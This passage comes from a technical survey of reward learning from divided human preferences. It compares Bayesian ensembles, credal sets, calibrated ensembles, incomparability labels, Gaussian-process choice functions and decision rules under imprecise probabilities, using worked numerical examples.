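
A bell curve is also a poor description of two groups with opposing preferences. The groups in the running example have reward gaps of 2.20 and −0.85, but a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation is centred on 0.67, a gap that neither group has. A separate variance for each response also can't show that the people who like A are the same people who dislike C, but a set of whole reward functions can.

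Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let annotators differ in a narrower way. Everyone shares one reward function, but some people follow it more consistently:

$$P(A\succ B\mid x)=\sigma\big(s(x)\,[r(A)-r(B)]\big).$$

Here $x$ describes the annotator, by age for example, and $s(x)$ is that person's "rationality". An expert has a high $s$, a careless annotator has an $s$ near zero, and someone who tends to choose the worse response has a negative $s$. The model can fit the running example exactly, with a reward gap of 2.20, $s=1$ for the first group and $s=-0.39$ for the second, but this treats the second group's taste as a mistake. The confidence interval for the reward then narrows around the first group's opinion as labels accumulate.

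### One list of members, two readings

A Bayesian ensemble needs a weight $q_k$ for each member, with the weights adding up to 1. It then gives the probability

$$\bar p=\sum_k q_k\,p_k.$$

A credal set built from the same members gives the bounds $\min_k p_k$ and $\max_k p_k$. It contains the $\bar p$ for every choice of weights, while a Bayesian ensemble uses only one. This is the only formal difference between the two methods, and it makes them sensitive to different things.

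| Members' probabilities for A | Equal-weight average | Standard deviation | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| 0.6 nineteen times, 0.1 once | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.1 to 0.6 |

Adding a second copy of the first group's model moves the ensemble average by ten percentage points but does not change the credal set's bounds. One bad training run among twenty barely affects the average but greatly widens the bounds.

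The hull of an ordinary ensemble, treated as a credal set, also gets wider as more models are trained, even though they add no new information about people. If members trained on resamples of 100 pooled labels scatter around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average distance between the lowest and highest is about 0.14 with 8 members, 0.18 with 20 and 0.25 with 100. The standard deviation doesn't have this problem. Taking the hull is therefore sensible only if the developer has a reason to admit each member, for example because it represents a group of users or a written principle. Members that differ only in their random seeds should normally be averaged. Equal weights are a natural choice for them because they are interchangeable, but equal weights on two groups of users amount to a claim that half of all users belong to each.

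### Choosing the weights to match the votes

One way to justify the weights is to tie them to annotators' votes. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, do this without knowing who gave which label. Each member counts as a firm vote for the response it scores higher. An ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the members that favour A equals the share of annotators who do. The error is the average squared difference:

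$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\textstyle\sum_k q_k\,\mathbf{1}[r_k(A)>r_k(B)]-p^*(A,B)\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $p^*$ is the true share. For a 60–40 split, a member that favours A with weight 0.6 and one that favours B with weight 0.4 have no error.

Halpern and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated ensemble in general, even with one prompt and known shares. Approximate calibration requires few members. If $k$ annotators drawn at random each contribute their own reward function with weight $1/k$, the total weight favouring A has a variance of $p^*(1-p^*)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. Some ensemble of $1/(4\varepsilon)$ members, rounded up, must therefore have a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$. Twenty-five members are enough for a typical error of 0.1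 in the predicted shares. However, a developer cannot build an ensemble this way, because nobody observes an annotator's complete reward function.

The practical method trains reward models one at a time. Each new model is trained on the difference between the observed vote shares and the current ensemble's predictions, and the method then recalculates all the weights. The models need not resemble any real group of voters. Real groups cannot be identified from anonymous vote shares, so Halpern and colleagues aim for any ensemble that matches the shares.

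Calibration is enough for averages of votes, but relying on it for bounds is risky. The two populations in the earlier example both split 50–50 on every pair, but everyone's second choice is B in one and A in the other. An ensemble with two equally weighted members can match either population, and each ensemble is perfectly calibrated to both. If a developer drops the weights and looks for a response that no member ranks last, the first ensemble recommends B and the second recommends A. The recommendation therefore depends on which ensemble training happened to produce.

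Weights also make extreme members easier to handle. Removing members that carry a tenth of the total weight, then rescaling the rest, changes any predicted share by at most 0.1. Halpern and colleagues use this to prove that a calibrated ensemble can drop its most extreme reward functions with limited loss. A hull has no similar limit, because one member with a weight of 0.001 can set the lower bound on every pair.

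### What the experiments measured

The experiments on these methods measure different things, and only one of them measures how well a model reproduces the division among annotators.

*RewardUQ* measures accuracy and calibration. Its researchers trained reward models on three preference datasets with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, using language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on RewardBench. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two responses don't overlap. The main score combines $T$ and $F$, the shares of true and false predictions, with $CT$ and $CF$, the shares that are confident and true or confident and false:

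$$\frac{CT}{T+0.2F}-\frac{CF}{F+0.2T}.$$

A model with 80% accuracy and no uncertainty scores 0.40. A model with the same accuracy that is confident in half of its correct predictions and a tenth of its incorrect ones scores 0.42, so in this case useful uncertainty raises the score only slightly.

The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of small networks on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 62,000 comparisons. Starting from a language model already tuned as a reward model often helped more than changing the method. The gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies was typically below 0.10, and the corresponding error for the bounds was below 0.04. The bound error counts only violations, so an interval from 0 to 1 would score perfectly. The Bayesian last layer did strikingly well given that its uncertainty ignores how people voted. RewardBench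 has one preferred answer per pair, and a model can score better on it by assigning high uncertainty to unfamiliar responses, but not by identifying contested ones.

Fang and colleagues trained on data with several annotators per comparison, including MultiPref and HelpSteer3. They also tested on the RewardBench and PPE-P benchmarks. The results below are for Llama 3.2 3B, and the anchored model also used quality labels from a DeepSeek V4 Flash judge. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual label, so lower is better.

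| Training data and model | RewardBench accuracy | Brier score | PPE-P accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref: Bradley-Terry, vote shares | 71.7% | 0.209 | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref: Bradley-Terry, majority votes | 75.9% | 0.194 | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| MultiPref: mean and variance | 73.2% | 0.201 | 57.7% | 0.242 |
| MultiPref: mean and variance, anchored | 80.4% | 0.167 | 58.2% | 0.239 |
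| HelpSteer3: Bradley-Terry, vote shares | 79.4% | 0.169 | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3: Bradley-Terry, majority votes | 77.7% | 0.178 | 60.3% | 0.285 |
| HelpSteer3: mean and variance | 78.7% | 0.168 | 60.3% | 0.264 |
| HelpSteer3: mean and variance, anchored | 83.8% | 0.141 | 61.4% | 0.246 |

Predicting a variance made little difference by itself. The anchored models did much better on RewardBench, but they were also trained on a strong judge's judgments of individual responses. The comparison does not include a Bradley-Terry model with the same extra labels, so the improvement may come from the judge rather than from the variance. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref did slightly better on PPE-P than the anchored model. A benchmark with one preferred answer per pair also cannot be used to check whether the fitted variance matches how much people's preferences vary.

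Liu and colleagues measured *coverage*, which is how often a confidence interval contains the true value. They simulated data from their own model 2,000 times for each sample size. With 200, 400 and 600 comparisons, their 95% intervals covered the true parameters 95.8%, 94.8% and 95.2% of the time, and the average length fell from 2.55 to 1.64 to 1.26. The intervals were about as reliable as intended, but even with 600 comparisons they were long compared with the true values, which lay between 0.25 and 0.5. These results are good evidence about the mathematics when a shared reward exists, but a divided population may not have one.

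The experiments by Halpern and colleagues come closest to measuring how faithfully an ensemble reproduces the division among annotators. They trained ensembles of eight reward models from Llama 3 8B on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a set of Reddit summaries and PersonalLLM, whose "annotators" are ten other reward models. On held-out prompts, ensembles of two to four members matched the vote shares better than any single model that always commits to one response. The improvement levelled off at around six members. The members also ranked responses differently from one another, though less so on the Reddit data.

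The single-model baseline is weak, however. On a 60–40 pair, a model that commits to A has a squared error of at least 0.16, while a Bradley-Terry model that predicts 0.6 has zero error. The experiment therefore shows that several firm votes represent a split better than one firm vote does. It does not show that an ensemble predicts splits better than an ordinary probability does. The test is also limited by having only four annotators per pair. When the true share is 60%, the observed share varies so much that even a perfect ensemble would have an average squared error of 0.06.

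None of these experiments trains one reward model for each known group and compares averaging with bounding.

### What a Bayesian can do with groups

The Bayesian reply is that pooled ensembles lose the division because their designers left the groups out of the model. A *hierarchical model* includes them. It treats each group's unknown probability of preferring A as a draw from a wider population of groups, and it places another distribution on $w$, the share of users who resemble the first group. For the running example with plentiful labels, the model would keep 0.9 for the first group, 0.3 for the second, and a distribution over $0.3+0.6w$, the share of all users who prefer A. A developer can report all of this and postpone averaging it into a single number until she has to choose.

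Hierarchical models also handle small groups better than a hull of raw estimates does. Suppose the other groups' labels provide as much information about a new group as ten imaginary labels, six of them for A. If the new group supplies two real labels, both for B, the model's estimate for A is 6/12, or 0.5. The raw estimate is 0, so those two labels alone would bring the credal set's lower bound down to 0. With 2,000 labels from the new group, the imaginary ones would hardly affect the model's estimate.

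A single probability is also easier to test. If a model gives many pairs a probability of 0.6, a developer can check whether about 60% of the choices go to the first response. An interval from 0.3 to 0.9 is much harder to prove wrong. A model can pass this test without capturing the division, since 0.6 can be correct for the annotators as a whole while being 0.3 away from each group's probability. A hierarchical model can pass a stricter test that checks its predictions for each group separately.

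Weights also let a developer calculate whether information is worth its price. In the earlier example, showing A instead of B was worth $4p-3$ units per user, where $p$ is the share who prefer A. If she considers every $w$ between 0 and 1 equally likely, the average $p$ is 0.6 and she should show B. A perfect survey of users would lead her to show A instead whenever $w$ exceeds 0.75. This has probability 0.25 and an average gain of 0.3 units, so the survey is worth 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 units per user. Without weights, she can only say that it is worth between 0 and 0.45 units per user.

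### Guessed weights and known weights

This calculation is questionable because it assumes that every $w$ is equally likely. An equally ignorant developer might instead spread her uncertainty evenly over the reward gap, from −0.85 to 2.20. She would also show B, but her average $p$ would be 0.64 and she would value the survey at about 0.12 units. If the survey costs 0.10 per user, one developer would run it and the other wouldn't, even though they have the same evidence about users. Defenders of imprecise probability object to this kind of precision. A credal set shows that the decision to run the survey depends on a choice of distribution that the evidence doesn't support.

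Many Bayesian statisticians already respond to the problem by repeating an analysis with several priors and checking whether the answer changes. In practice, those priors form a credal set. Similarly, a developer with two groups could keep a hierarchical model for everything she has data on and use a set of distributions only for $w$.

Discarding known weights is the opposite mistake, and it can lead to a large loss of utility. If a reliable survey finds that 99% of users resemble the first group, the share who prefer A is 0.894 and showing A gains 0.58 units per user. The hull of the two groups still runs from 0.3 to 0.9, so a developer who guards against its worst member would show B and lose that gain, even though she knows her users don't match that worst case. Bounds on the groups' tastes are useful for finding what everyone accepts, but they predict overall preferences poorly when the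 mix of users is known.

Most developers will know something in between. If they know only that $w$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, $p$ lies between 0.54 and 0.66, and B is better throughout, so they don't need exact weights. If $w$ lies between 0.7 and 0.8, $p$ lies between 0.72 and 0.78. A then loses 0.12 units per user at the low end and gains 0.12 at the high end, so the choice depends on a weight that nobody has measured.

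## Letting people say that two options cannot be ranked

Almost every method so far uses labels that mark one response as the winner. A developer could instead let annotators say that neither response wins. Some interfaces already have a "tie" button, but people can press it for different reasons, only some of which require more than one utility function.

### Why an annotator might not choose

An annotator may press "tie" for three different reasons, but the button records the same tie each time. Suppose a patient asks about a worrying symptom, and response A is more accurate while response B is kinder. The annotator may be *indifferent*, meaning she finds the two responses equally good. She may be *uncertain*, perhaps because she doesn't know whether a medical claim in A is true. Or she may find the responses *incomparable* because she has no fixed rate for trading accuracy against kindness,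 even though she knows all the facts.

The usual way to tell indifference from incomparability is the *small-improvement test*. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, applies it to Sartre's story of a student who must either join the Free French forces or stay with his elderly mother, and who finds neither option better. Suppose he then learns that he could contribute slightly more to the war. If the two options had been equal, he would now prefer to join, because anything better than one of two equal options is also better than the other. If he still has no preference, the options were not equal. A developer could run the same test by correcting a small mistake in A and asking the annotator again.

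The test can mislead when people don't notice small differences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a person who has a single utility but can rank two options only if their utilities differ by more than a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, A is worth 1.0 and B is worth 1.4, so she can't rank them. If a correction raises A to 1.6, she can see that it is better than the old A but still can't rank it against B, so the test wrongly suggests that A and B are incomparable. A bigger improvement would correct the mistake, since raising A by more than twice the threshold always makes it beat B. If she instead had separate utilities for accuracy and kindness, and preferred A only when it was better on both, no gain in accuracy would be enough as long as B was kinder.

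A small improvement to one option may also leave someone undecided if she has suspended judgement about a medical claim, but she might form a preference after looking the claim up. Sartre's student could know exactly what each choice would achieve and still be torn. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between people who can't compare two options because information is missing or the request is ambiguous, and people whose objectives conflict.

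### What forced choices look like from outside

Benavoli and colleagues prove a lemma about a person with two utilities who must choose even when her utilities conflict. She puts a weight $w$ on the first utility and $1-w$ on the second, and the weight varies from one choice to the next. It follows a Beta distribution with mean $t$ and strength $s$, and a larger $s$ means less variation. If $x$ is better than $y$ by $d_1$ on the first utility and by $d_2$ on the second (a negative number if $x$ is worse), she chooses $x$ when

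$$w\,d_1+(1-w)\,d_2>0.$$

The left side has mean $t\,d_1+(1-t)\,d_2$. Rewriting it as $d_2+w(d_1-d_2)$ shows that its standard deviation is the standard deviation of $w$ times $|d_1-d_2|$. For large $s$, the weight follows something close to a bell curve, so

$$P(x\succ y)\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{t\,d_1+(1-t)\,d_2}{\tau\,|d_1-d_2|}\right),\qquad \tau^2=\frac{t(1-t)}{s}.$$

The same formula describes a person who has one utility, the average of the two at weight $t$, and chooses with random noise that is larger for some pairs than for others. With $t=0.6$ and $s=24$, $\tau$ is 0.1.

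| Differences on the two utilities | Average advantage of $x$ | Standard deviation | Chooses $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 and −2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 84% |
| +2 and +1 | 1.6 | 0.1 | almost 100% |
| +0.4 and +0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 100% |

$x$ has the same average advantage in the first and third rows, but she wavers only in the first, where her utilities conflict. The apparent noise in her choices therefore shows where she faces a trade-off.

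Enough repeated choices by one person could therefore expose the conflict without any new label. Suppose we add an option $z$ to the pair in the first row, and $z$ is better than $y$ by 1.6 on the first utility and worse by 2.4 on the second. She chooses $y$ over $z$ about half the time. But $x$ is better than $z$ by 0.4 on both utilities, so she always chooses $x$ over $z$. A Bradley-Terry model that matched her choices between $x$ and $y$ and between $y$ and $z$ would predict that she chooses $x$ over $z$ only 84% of the time.

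But the absence of noise doesn't rule out a conflict. If $s$ were 2,400 instead of 24, she would choose $x$ in the first row almost every time, and so would seem decisive about two options that she can't rank.

Benavoli and colleagues conclude that current alignment procedures are "flawed from the start" because they collect forced choices, but the lemma supports a weaker claim. The person chooses $x$ more than half the time exactly when $x$ is better at her average weight, so a developer who is content with that weight still learns which response to favour, but not which of her choices depended on a trade-off. That information is important for an assistant that has to decide when to ask, and the paper uses the lemma to argue that an assistant may stop deferring to someone who merely looks unreliable.

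Discarding the comparisons that people decline to make, which Drago and colleagues describe as common practice, can distort the preference data more than forcing a choice. In the earlier example where 20 of 100 people prefer A and 80 have no preference, forced choices give A 60% of the labels. If the 80 abstain and the developer discards their comparisons, A gets 100%.

Some behavioural evidence also suggests that declining to choose is informative. Drago and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Tversky and Shafir, in which people put off a decision more often when the options conflicted. They also cite Costa-Gomes and colleagues (2022), who found that people who were allowed to defer chose more consistently than people who had to choose, and that incomplete preferences explained their behaviour better than the standard model of rational choice. Both studies were about choice in general, not annotators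 comparing chatbot responses.

### Keeping several options

Annotators can also express incomparability by picking more than one option from a list. *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2023) studies *choice functions*, which assign to each set of options the subset that a person keeps. If she rejects an option, she prefers at least one of the others to it, but she doesn't have to say which. If she keeps two, she may be indifferent between them or find them incomparable. The paper assumes that no two distinct options are ever equal, so its model treats both cases as incomparability.

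In the model, every option has several hidden utilities. A person rejects an option if another option beats it on all of them, and keeps the rest. In the paper's example, three options have utilities (1, 0), (0.54, −0.84) and (0, 1). The person rejects the second because the first has higher values for both utilities, and keeps the other two.

People make mistakes, so the model adds noise of size $\sigma$. For two options and two utilities, the probability that she keeps both is

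$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{d_1}{\sigma}\right)\Phi\!\left(\frac{d_2}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{-d_1}{\sigma}\right)\Phi\!\left(\frac{-d_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

The two products are the probabilities that $x$ appears better on both utilities and that $y$ does. With $\sigma=1$, she keeps both options 96% of the time if the differences are +2 and −2, and 17% of the time if they are +2 and +1. The trade-off looked like noise under forced choice, but now it produces a distinctive answer. For longer lists, the likelihood is a product over all pairs of kept options and all rejected options. Each pair contributes the probability that neither option beats the other on every utility, and each rejected option contributes the probability that some kept option beats it on every utility.

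The model learns each hidden utility with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions in which similar options tend to have similar utilities. The observed choices make some functions more probable and others less. The updated distribution has no convenient form, so Benavoli and colleagues approximate it with a Gaussian distribution. They choose the number of utilities by estimating how well models with different numbers predict choices left out of the training data.

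They report that, in simulations, this model was more accurate and more robust than an earlier neural network based on the same idea. In an illustration from the 2025 paper by Benavoli and colleagues, 100 choices among 60 options were enough for a Gaussian-process model to recover two hidden utilities, but only up to order-preserving transformations. It learned how each utility ranks the options, but not how much better one option is than another.

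Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026) bring together nine such models, with software and five applications, in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*. They note that the hidden utilities could also belong to different people, and warn that the amount of computation can grow factorially with the size of the choice set. The tutorial leaves out reinforcement learning from human feedback, so its applications are not evidence about reward models for chatbots.

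### A fourth label for reinforcement learning

Drago and colleagues come closer to that setting. An expert compares two *trajectories*, which are sequences of situations and actions, and answers that the first is better, that the second is better, that they are equally good, or that they are incomparable. Let $\delta_i$ be the first trajectory's advantage on objective $i$, and $\bar\delta$ the average advantage. Each label gets a score:

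$$h_{\succ}=\tfrac12\sum_i\delta_i,\qquad h_{\prec}=-\tfrac12\sum_i\delta_i,\qquad h_{\approx}=\alpha,\qquad h_{\parallel}=\beta+\gamma\sqrt{\sum_i(\delta_i-\bar\delta)^2}.$$

The probability of a label is $e$ raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all four labels. $\alpha$ sets how readily the expert says "equal", $\beta$ sets how readily she says "incomparable", and $\gamma$ sets how strongly she reacts to conflict. The table uses $\alpha=\ln 2$, $\beta=0$ and $\gamma=0.5$.

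| Differences on two objectives | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 and +1 | 55% | 3% | 25% | 18% |
| +2 and −2 | 12% | 12% | 25% | 51% |
| 0 and 0 | 20% | 20% | 40% | 20% |

The log-odds of "first better" against "second better" equal the sum of the differences in the objectives. A developer who ignored the other two labels would therefore get an ordinary Bradley-Terry model whose reward is the sum of the objectives. The incomparability label adds information about how the objectives conflict, but the model fixes their weights as equal.

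The algorithm picks the utilities and parameters that make the observed labels most probable, then passes the learned rewards to a standard method for reinforcement learning with several objectives. With a Bradley-Terry model and linear rewards, this fitting step has no misleading local optima. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, any model that handles incomparability sensibly loses the convexity behind this guarantee. In the table, "incomparable" has a probability of 51% when the differences are +2 and −2 or −2 and +2, but only 20% at the midpoint between them, so an optimiser may have to pass through a worse fit to reach a better one.

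If the optimiser finds the best fit, the gap between the true and learned label distributions shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ labelled pairs. If it gets stuck at a local optimum, the bound has an extra term that more data doesn't remove. This term is proportional to how often the expert says "incomparable", so the guarantee is weakest where the new label is most useful. For two objectives, the paper gives a procedure that finds the best fit by solving a finite number of convex problems. The problem remains open for three or more objectives.

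The only experiment is an illustration on a five-by-five grid and involves no language model. A simulated expert labelled 5,000 pairs of 20-step trajectories using the same model that the algorithm then fitted, and the algorithm was also given the correct $\gamma$. With two objectives, reaching a corner and staying near the top row, the learned rewards matched the true ones closely, apart from a constant. With a third objective, avoiding obstacles, the algorithm wrongly included some of the penalty for obstacles in the other two rewards.

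### What more utilities cost

The leak is a symptom of a general problem, which is that the label probabilities depend only on the sum and spread of the differences. For three objectives, differences of +2, −1 and −1 have the same sum and spread as −2, +1 and +1. The labels therefore can't distinguish an option that is much better on one objective from one that is much worse on it. Drago and colleagues prove that, given sufficiently varied comparisons, two objectives can be recovered except for their names and the scale of the conflict between them. With three or more, infinitely many sets of rewards fit equally well.

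The policy that is best for the sum of the objectives is the same under all of these sets. With two objectives, a developer can also try other weights and be sure that no other policy beats the result on every objective. With three, she has that exact guarantee only for weights close to equal. Ideally, the model would make "incomparable" the most likely answer when the objectives strongly conflict, and less likely than a clear preference when one option is better on every objective. With four or more objectives, no value of $\gamma$ meets both requirements.

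Adding utilities also makes unanimous agreement rarer, just as adding annotators to a panel does. A model with many utilities can therefore explain almost any reluctance to choose while predicting very little. Drago and colleagues avoid part of this problem by assuming the developer knows the number of objectives.

A more practical objection is that annotators might press "incomparable" to avoid effort. A developer can estimate how often this happens by including pairs in which one response is plainly better in every way. If annotators press it on 10% of these pairs and on 30% of ordinary ones, and the same share press it without reading in both cases, then about 22% of attentive annotators find the ordinary pairs incomparable. But people are probably more tempted to avoid effort when a comparison is hard, so the true figure could be lower. Forcing a choice doesn't make careless annotators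 careful. If one in ten annotators clicks at random, a 90–10 split becomes 86–14, and a developer can't tell from the labels that random clicking caused the change.

Honest annotators can misuse the "incomparable" button too. Drago and colleagues cite Dhar's (1997) finding that people also put off choosing more often when options are similarly attractive, so some "incomparable" labels will really be near-ties. Separate buttons for "equal" and "incomparable" help only if annotators understand the difference, which is hard to explain without a thought experiment.

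A follow-up question would reduce both problems. If an annotator who declines to choose must then say which response is more accurate and which is kinder, declining takes at least as much work as choosing. Each answer is also tied to a named objective, so the rewards no longer get mixed together. Some existing methods use separate questions about helpfulness and harmlessness. But the developer has to name the objectives in advance and may miss the one that made the choice difficult.

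### Can a machine recognise a hard choice?

Wang argues that current AI agents cannot identify incomparability, which he calls incommensurability, because they are built as optimisers. An agent that maximises a weighted sum of its objectives assumes that every pair of options can be ranked. An agent can avoid that assumption by listing every option that no other option beats on all objectives, but the list does not separate incomparable options from the rest. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake could both be on it, if eating cake is one of the objectives, though nobody finds that choice hard. A bundle of three apples and four oranges and a bundle of one apple and seven oranges would also both be on it, whether the person choosing was indifferent between them or unable to rank them. Wang accepts that a language model can call a choice hard, but a model that answers a question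 about Lisbon and Barcelona isn't choosing between them.

This is a good objection to using raw objectives as the utilities, but a set of utilities learned from a person's choices can avoid it. By the multi-utility theorem, each utility in the set may trade one objective against another. Every utility that fits an ordinary person's choices would put preventing the Holocaust far above the cake, so the cake would drop off the list. In the fruit example, if an apple is always worth 1.5 oranges to someone, the two bundles are exactly equal. If her rate can be anything from 1 to 2 oranges, the first bundle is worth between one orange less and one orange more than the second. Adding half an orange to either bundle wouldn't settle the choice, so the bundles are incomparable by the small-improvement test, and a program can compute this. Wang himself thinks the identification problem may be solvable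 and sketches a solution that uses an ensemble.

For an assistant that acts on someone's behalf, correctly predicting when people find a choice hard seems to be what matters, though one could object that the program doesn't find the choice hard itself. Some philosophers raise another objection, that hard choices are hard only because we don't know which option is better. If they are right, a single utility and some uncertainty about it would be enough. Wang rejects this minority view but doesn't argue against it in the paper.

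His second problem is harder to answer. People often resolve a hard choice by deliberating until they form a preference, even though they have learned no new facts. Wang doubts that AI agents can do the same, since they would have to change their own objectives, and it isn't clear that we should want them to. This matters little for small choices, such as Lisbon or Barcelona, where tossing a coin is sensible. For more important choices, the agent can sometimes leave the decision to people. Wang describes a study of liver transplants that simulated hundreds of allocation policies, identified the ones that no other policy beat on every measure, and let policymakers choose among them. But a self-driving car has to choose a new trajectory at every time step and can't wait for people to decide, so it needs a rule for choosing between options that it cannot rank.

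## Rules for choosing under a set of probabilities

A system that has to act now needs a rule for choosing based on a set of probabilities. Decision theorists have proposed several, and these can lead to different choices even in a small example. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports a consensus that decisions should respect dominance, meaning that we shouldn't pick an option if another is better whatever the truth turns out to be. Choosing among the remaining options is harder.

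### Five responses and seven rules

Suppose two groups of users score five possible responses to a prompt, and the first group's share of users, $w$, is between 0.3 and 0.7. A response that scores $a$ with the first group and $b$ with the second has an expected score of $wa+(1-w)b$. The table gives each response's lowest and highest expected scores over this range, along with its largest *regret*, which is the most its expected score can fall below that of the best response for the same $w$.

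| Response | First group | Second group | Lowest expected score | Highest expected score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| C | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| E | 9 | −1 | 2 | 6 | 5 |

At $w=0.3$, for example, A's expected score is 3 and B's is 7, so A's regret is 4. As before, these averages assume that a point means the same to both groups.

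The next table applies seven rules to these responses. For the Hurwicz rule, the developer picks a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and a higher $\alpha$ makes the rule more pessimistic.

| Rule | Options it keeps | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin | Those with the highest lower expectation | C |
| Gamma-maximax | Those with the highest upper expectation | A and B |
| Hurwicz | Those with the highest value of $\alpha$ × lower + $(1-\alpha)$ × upper expectation | C if $\alpha$ is above 0.625, A and B if it is below |
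| Minimax regret | Those with the smallest largest regret | C |
| Interval dominance | Those whose upper expectation is not below any rival's lower expectation | A, B, C and E |
| Maximality | Those that no single rival beats under every admissible probability | A, B and C |
| E-admissibility | Those that are best under at least one admissible probability | A and B |

Maximality and E-admissibility sound similar, but they differ in the order of two quantifiers. An option $a$ survives if

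$$\text{maximality:}\quad \forall b\;\exists p\in\mathcal{C}:\ \mathbb{E}_p[a]\ge\mathbb{E}_p[b],\qquad\quad \text{E-admissibility:}\quad \exists p\in\mathcal{C}\;\forall b:\ \mathbb{E}_p[a]\ge\mathbb{E}_p[b].$$

C is better than A when $w$ is 0.3 and better than B when $w$ is 0.7, so no single option is better than C at every $w$. But at every $w$ either A or B is worth at least 5, so C is never the best of the five.

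Interval dominance keeps E even though both groups score it one point below A. The expected scores of E run from 2 to 6 and those of A from 3 to 7. The rule checks only whether these intervals overlap and does not account for both scores depending on the same $w$. Some versions of the rule first remove any option that another option matches or beats in every possible case, which would remove both D (because of C) and E (because of A).

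*How to Choose Among Choice Functions* (Bradley, 2015) compares a credal set to a committee with one member for each admissible probability. E-admissibility permits an option if at least one member ranks it best. Maximality rejects an option only if every member prefers the same alternative. In the example, each member represents a possible mix of users. E-admissibility therefore permits any response that is best under some admissible mix, while maximality leaves two responses unranked if the mixes disagree about which is better. Gamma-maximin evaluates each response under its least favourable mix and so chooses C, which neither group likes best. Minimax regret also chooses C, because it limits how much better the developer could have done had she known the true mix.

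### Which rules imply which

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018; first appeared in 2007) compares all of these rules except Hurwicz and minimax regret. Troffaes proves that every Gamma-maximax option is E-admissible, every E-admissible option is maximal, and every maximal option survives interval dominance. Gamma-maximin options are also maximal, but they need not be E-admissible, as C shows.

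No rival has a higher upper expectation than a Gamma-maximax option, so the option is best under the probability at which it reaches its upper expectation, and is therefore E-admissible. If an option is best under some probability, no rival is better under every probability, so the option is maximal. Interval dominance never removes a maximal option, because a rival whose lower expectation exceeds an option's upper expectation is better under every probability.

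Hurwicz and minimax regret also choose only maximal options if the credal set is closed. A rival that is better under every admissible probability then has a higher lower expectation, a higher upper expectation and a smaller maximum regret, so both rules rank it higher.

Troffaes compares the rules using six bets on a coin that lands heads with a probability between 28% and 70%. Gamma-maximin and Gamma-maximax each pick a single bet, but they pick different ones. E-admissibility keeps three bets, maximality keeps four and interval dominance keeps five. One of the E-admissible bets is a compromise that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, which is best when the probability of heads is between 2/5 and 2/3. E-admissibility can therefore keep a compromise, but it excludes C because C's score of 4.5 is too low. If both groups scored C at 5.5, it would be the best response for every $w$ between 0.45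 and 0.55.

With only one admissible probability, all seven rules reduce to maximising expected utility, so that principle can't help us choose between them. Betting arguments don't help much either. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003) considers someone who accepts only bets that her rule strictly favours over not betting. It proves that no finite collection of such bets can guarantee her a loss, whether she uses Gamma-maximin, maximality or E-admissibility. According to *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020), people often choose a rule because it is familiar, convenient or easy to compute. The paper recommends deciding which properties our choices should have before picking a rule that guarantees them.

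### What has to be computed

If there are finitely many outcomes and linear constraints define the credal set, an option's lower expectation can be computed with a linear program. The program minimises the option's expected score over the outcome probabilities that satisfy the constraints. Maximising the expected score instead gives the upper expectation.

| Rule | Linear programs for $k$ options | For five options |
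|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin or Gamma-maximax | $k$ | 5 |
| Hurwicz | $2k$ | 10 |
| Interval dominance | $2k-1$ | 9 |
| Maximality or minimax regret | $k^2-k$ | 20 |
| E-admissibility | $k$, each with $k$ extra constraints | 5 |

The count for interval dominance comes from *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and interval dominance* (Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, 2021). It is enough to find the option with the highest lower expectation and compare that value with every other option's upper expectation.

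Checking maximality requires the lower expectation of the difference in score between each option and each rival. These numbers also give the regrets, because the most by which B's expected score can exceed A's is the negative of the lower expectation of A's score minus B's. For E-admissibility, each program searches for a single probability in the set under which the option's expected score is at least as high as every rival's.

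A developer who has a list of the set's extreme points can skip the linear programs for every rule except E-admissibility. Regret is convex, so it is largest at an extreme point, and lower and upper expectations also occur at extreme points. But if C were worth 5.5 to everyone, checking only $w=0.3$ and $w=0.7$ would not reveal that C is E-admissible.

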